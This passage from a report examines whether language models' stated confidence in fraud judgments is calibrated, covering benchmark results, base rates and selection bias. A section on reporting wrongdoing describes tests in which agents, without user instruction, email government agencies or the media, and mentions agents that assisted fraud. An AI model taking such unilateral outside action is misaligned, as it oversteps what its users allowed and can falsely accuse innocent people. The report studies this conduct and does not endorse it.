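| Mobile money, simulated | 0.13% | under 1% / 100% | 15% / 85% | 55% / 92% |

Without past cases, the flags were hardly better than random. On the simulated credit card data, the model caught 77 percent of the frauds, but so few of its flags were correct that it must have flagged more than half of all transactions. Some of the data contained little information the model could use, since the real credit card records are mostly anonymous numbered variables. But even with no useful information, a calibrated model should give nearly every transaction the lowest rating, because nearly every transaction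 is legitimate.

Showing the models past cases helped greatly, though they sometimes just copied the most common label in those examples. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so the study can't show whether the ratings were calibrated.

Banks' monitoring systems produce large numbers of money-laundering alerts, most of them false. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested whether language models could choose which alerts to pass to an investigator, using synthetic alerts modeled on a bank's confidential data. When a model saw only the alert and its transactions, 31 percent of the alerts it passed on were truly suspicious, and it caught 60 percent of the suspicious ones. With access to bank policies, customer records and similar cases, and with extra checks on its reasoning, the figures rose to 53 and 75 percent. The model had to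 state its confidence in every reply, but the reported results don't include a measure of how accurate that confidence was.

The most realistic material on accounting fraud is in Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*. They took 84 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had acted against accounting misconduct, and set models three tasks:

- **Explanations for profits.** The model saw the original and corrected accounts and judged whether management's explanation was correct or misleading. GPT-5.5 called all 34 explanations misleading, which was right every time.
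- **Misleading passages.** The model read a passage from a company's report and judged whether it was misleading. All 294 were, but GPT-5.5 recognized only 4 percent of them.
- **Type of fraud.** The model read a description of the misconduct and chose one of five categories. GPT-5.5 was right 52 percent of the time.

The first two tasks contain no innocent cases, so they can't measure false alarms, and a program that always answered "misleading" would get full marks on both. A perfect score on the first therefore doesn't prove skill. The contrast between the tasks is still informative, because corrected accounts come close to an admission that the original figures were wrong, while the passage alone may look like any other company's report. With only the passage, GPT-5.5 almost always found nothing wrong. The study did not include a question about confidence, so we don't know whether the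 model would have stated 55 percent or 95 percent confidence in those answers.

### What 90 percent means when fraud is rare

Most of these test sets contain far more wrongdoing than ordinary business does, which changes how often a given stated confidence is correct. Suppose a model assigns a probability of fraud of 90 percent or more to 80 percent of fraudulent cases and 8 percent of innocent ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases as fraud becomes rarer.

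| Share of fraud | Frauds at 90% or more | Innocent cases at 90% or more | Share that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 400 | 91% |
| 10% | 800 | 720 | 53% |
| 2% | 160 | 784 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 799 | 1% |

The model behaves identically in every row. On a half-and-half test set, its 90s look well calibrated, but at a company where 2 percent of suppliers cheat, five out of six of those suppliers are innocent. With $b$ as the base rate, the odds that a flagged case is fraud are

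$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{0.80}{0.08}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 10, so even odds become 10 to 1, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 10 to 49. For 90 percent of its flags at the second company to be right, the model could flag only about 18 of the 9,800 innocent suppliers, instead of 784. The AUROC is the same in every row because it compares frauds with innocent cases regardless of how many there are of each.

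In a mailbox where 2 percent of messages were phishing, fewer than 5 percent of Gemini's flags would be right if it caught phishing emails and wrongly flagged legitimate ones at the same rates as in the phishing test.

Average overconfidence is also a poor guide when fraud is rare. Suppose the invented model states 90 percent for every case it flags and 18 percent for every other case. These estimates are almost perfectly calibrated on the half-and-half set. At the company where 2 percent of suppliers cheat, only 0.4 percent of the unflagged suppliers are frauds, so the model's estimate is far too high for them too.

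The model looks underconfident, though, when its confidence in its answers is compared with its accuracy. It gives each unflagged supplier an 82 percent chance of being innocent, and 99.6 percent of them are. Across all suppliers, its average confidence is 83 percent and its accuracy is 92 percent. An overall figure would therefore show 9 points of underconfidence, even though the model is overconfident by 73 points when it flags fraud. Its Brier score is about 0.096, almost five times as bad as the 0.020 it would get by forecasting a 2 percent chance of fraud for every supplier.

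If the company knows both base rates, it can correct the numbers. Moving from a test set with even odds to a population with odds of 1 to 49 means dividing the odds behind each stated probability by 49:

| Calibrated on the half-and-half set | Where 2 percent are fraud |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

This works only if the frauds and the innocent cases in the test set resemble those at the company. It also shows how harmful bunching is when fraud is rare. The difference between 95 and 99.9 percent then separates a case that is probably innocent from one that is almost certainly fraud, and it is lost if a model gives 95 percent for both.

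The company could instead tell the agent how rare fraud is, but the agent might not adjust correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts AI had written, then had them judge individual texts. The base models gave this share too little weight, while the post-trained versions gave it too much in five of six model families. How much the models adjusted depended on the wording, and the study measured their log-odds, which may differ from the probability they would state. An agent that gave too much weight to a 2 percent base rate would dismiss some real frauds.

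The base rate can also change. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, trained a conventional prediction program on cryptocurrency transactions and tested it on later ones. Illicit transactions made up 11.6 percent of labeled cases in the training period but 4.6 percent in the test period. The program's ranking also got worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.98 in an intermediate validation period to 0.85 in the final test. A company that corrects its agent's numbers using last year's cases could face both problems.

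### Which cases get an answer

Trivia questions come with an answer key, but a model's judgment about a suspected fraud can be marked only after somebody investigates. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that investigating every record in detail costs too much, so investigators concentrate on those that seem most likely to be fraudulent. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all records.

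Suppose the company's agent flags 944 of 10,000 suppliers, as in the 2 percent row above, and the company can investigate 100 of them. Its staff choose suppliers they already doubted, and 50 turn out to be frauds. The company might conclude that about 50 percent of the suppliers the agent flags with 90 percent confidence are frauds, when the true share is 17 percent. The 40 frauds that the agent missed remain recorded as honest suppliers.

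Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. If investigators don't look deeply enough to uncover a real fraud, they will record the case as innocent, and a model that justifiably put the chance of fraud at 90 percent will be marked as confidently wrong. Leaving out unresolved cases doesn't solve this. Khaleghpour and McKinney follow standard practice in excluding transactions with unknown status, so their results describe only transactions that someone could classify.

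In the anti-money-laundering work, a positive label means that a transaction should be reported, not that laundering has been proven. A bank may have to report a transaction that later proves harmless, so a model can be well calibrated about which transactions should be reported but badly overconfident about which ones involve laundering.

### Innocent explanations and intent

A suspicious-looking file often lacks the fact that would explain it. Two identical invoices might be fraud, or the supplier might have agreed by phone to split a delivery, which nobody writes down until someone asks. Models only imperfectly lowered their confidence in a diagnosis when a scan was hidden, and a file shows even less sign of a missing phone call. When 49 in 50 suppliers are honest, innocent explanations that are individually unlikely can still account for most of the odd-looking files.

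Fraud also requires intent, which is another difference from a trivia question. A false figure might come from a deliberate lie, a typing error or an honest misreading of an accounting rule. The probability of fraud is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{fraud}) = P(\text{figure is false}) \times P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{figure is false})$$

If an agent is 90 percent sure that an invoice is false, and 60 percent of such false invoices are deliberate, the probability of fraud is 54 percent. An agent that writes "90 percent likely to be fraud" may have good evidence that the invoice is false but almost none that it was falsified deliberately. Asking the agent for the two probabilities separately would expose this.

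None of the tests above measures judgments of intent. Liu and colleagues describe fraudulent misstatements as often intentionally disguised, but in their tasks the model judges only whether an explanation or passage is misleading and what kind of manipulation occurred. It doesn't have to decide whether a manager was dishonest or careless. Tan, Ma and Zhang write that the definition of fraud can vary between institutions, products and regions. Qualified reviewers may disagree about borderline practices even when they agree on every fact.

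### Agents that report wrongdoing

Some better-known tests measure what an agent does when given evidence of misconduct. In 2025 the software developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench after Anthropic disclosed that Claude 4 might contact the authorities about wrongdoing if told to take initiative. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a test of how aggressively models report a user to government agencies or the media when they see bad behavior and have tools to send messages. According to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*, Browne found that xAI's Grok 4 would always report suspected wrongdoing.

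Agrawal and colleagues built a larger set of tests, WhistleBench, for *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues set out WhistleBench's definitions in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026). A model whistleblows if it tries to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or approval. An attempt counts if the model writes and sends an email to an official, the media or an internal authority, or saves incriminating messages in an unapproved place.

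Both tests count actions, so their percentages don't measure confidence. Willison reports that in one SnitchBench scenario, which asks the model to act boldly, the model contacted the government in 77.8 percent of runs. It might have been 99 percent sure of the wrongdoing each time, or 60 percent sure, and it might have been equally sure in the runs where it did nothing.

Whether an agent acts on suspected misconduct depends on how strong it thinks the evidence is, but also on its instructions, its tools and how it weighs a duty to report against a duty of confidentiality. A model told to act boldly may send an email when, with the same confidence but without that instruction, it would only warn the user.

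The evidence in these staged cases is also strong by design, so an agent that reports every time makes no factual mistake. Measuring calibration would require matching files with innocent explanations, some files with ambiguous evidence, and a stated probability of wrongdoing for each. The existing tests show that models can recognize signs of wrongdoing in documents and act on them, which makes false alarms a practical concern. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent case studies, including agents that assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers, but these also describe what the agents did rather than how confident they said they were.

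Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules for when a machine's report about the company that built it should count as protected whistleblowing. For example, the machine must use an approved channel, and its claim must be coherent and not contradicted by reliable evidence. None of the rules involves a probability. An accusation can be consistent with every document in the file and still have only a 17 percent chance of being true, so much would depend on the scheme's later stage of screening and verification.

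### Do the trivia results carry over?

With so little direct evidence, the company has to decide how much to infer from other kinds of questions. The main reason to expect similar behavior is that the same models produce the confidence ratings. Post-training and reward models that favor confident wording affect a model's answers on every subject, and developers are unlikely to have trained their models on many fraud cases with known outcomes. Michael and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average across their varied tasks. When models judged faked images, their ratings again bunched near the top of the scale, even though it ran from 1 to 7 instead of using familiar percentages.

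Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models imitate how people express confidence. If so, when an agent says it is 90 percent confident that fraud is occurring, that figure partly reflects how people write about suspected fraud. News stories and enforcement notices tend to cover cases with strong evidence, while suspicions that came to nothing seldom get published. A model trained on such text could associate odd invoices with guilt too strongly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

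The size and direction of the error are less certain. Single forecasts of world events were usually overconfident, but averages of several forecasts were underconfident, and models guessing lifespans were overconfident or underconfident depending on the permitted range. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on the questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote. The most accurate model they tested was not the best calibrated, so the company can't assume that the most capable model's numbers are sound.

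The direction of a model's error can change from one fraud task to another. With the same scale and no past cases, Gemma 3 27B caught 99 percent of the frauds among simulated credit card transactions by flagging nearly everything, but among real payments it flagged roughly a tenth of transactions and caught 5 percent of the frauds. GPT-5.5 judged every explanation misleading when it had the corrected accounts, and almost no passage misleading when it didn't. A single correction, such as subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence, would not work for both tasks in either pair.

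Models' tendency to use a few high numbers therefore probably carries over to fraud, along with some difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones among them, but the amount of overconfidence measured on trivia probably doesn't. The company would have reason to distrust a stated confidence of 90 percent even if the model had none of these problems on exam questions. Where fraud is rare, a warning is right 90 percent of the time only if the agent almost never gives one about an honest supplier, and none of the models in these studies came close to that when judging financial transactions without past cases.

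The company can check this cheaply by picking 20 suppliers at random from all those the agent rated at about 90 percent and investigating each one thoroughly. If the 90 percent rating is accurate, about 18 should be fraudulent, and the chance of finding 10 or fewer is less than 1 in 100,000. If the true figure is 17 percent, the company should find three or four. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish 80 percent from 90, but enough to show whether most of the accused suppliers are innocent.
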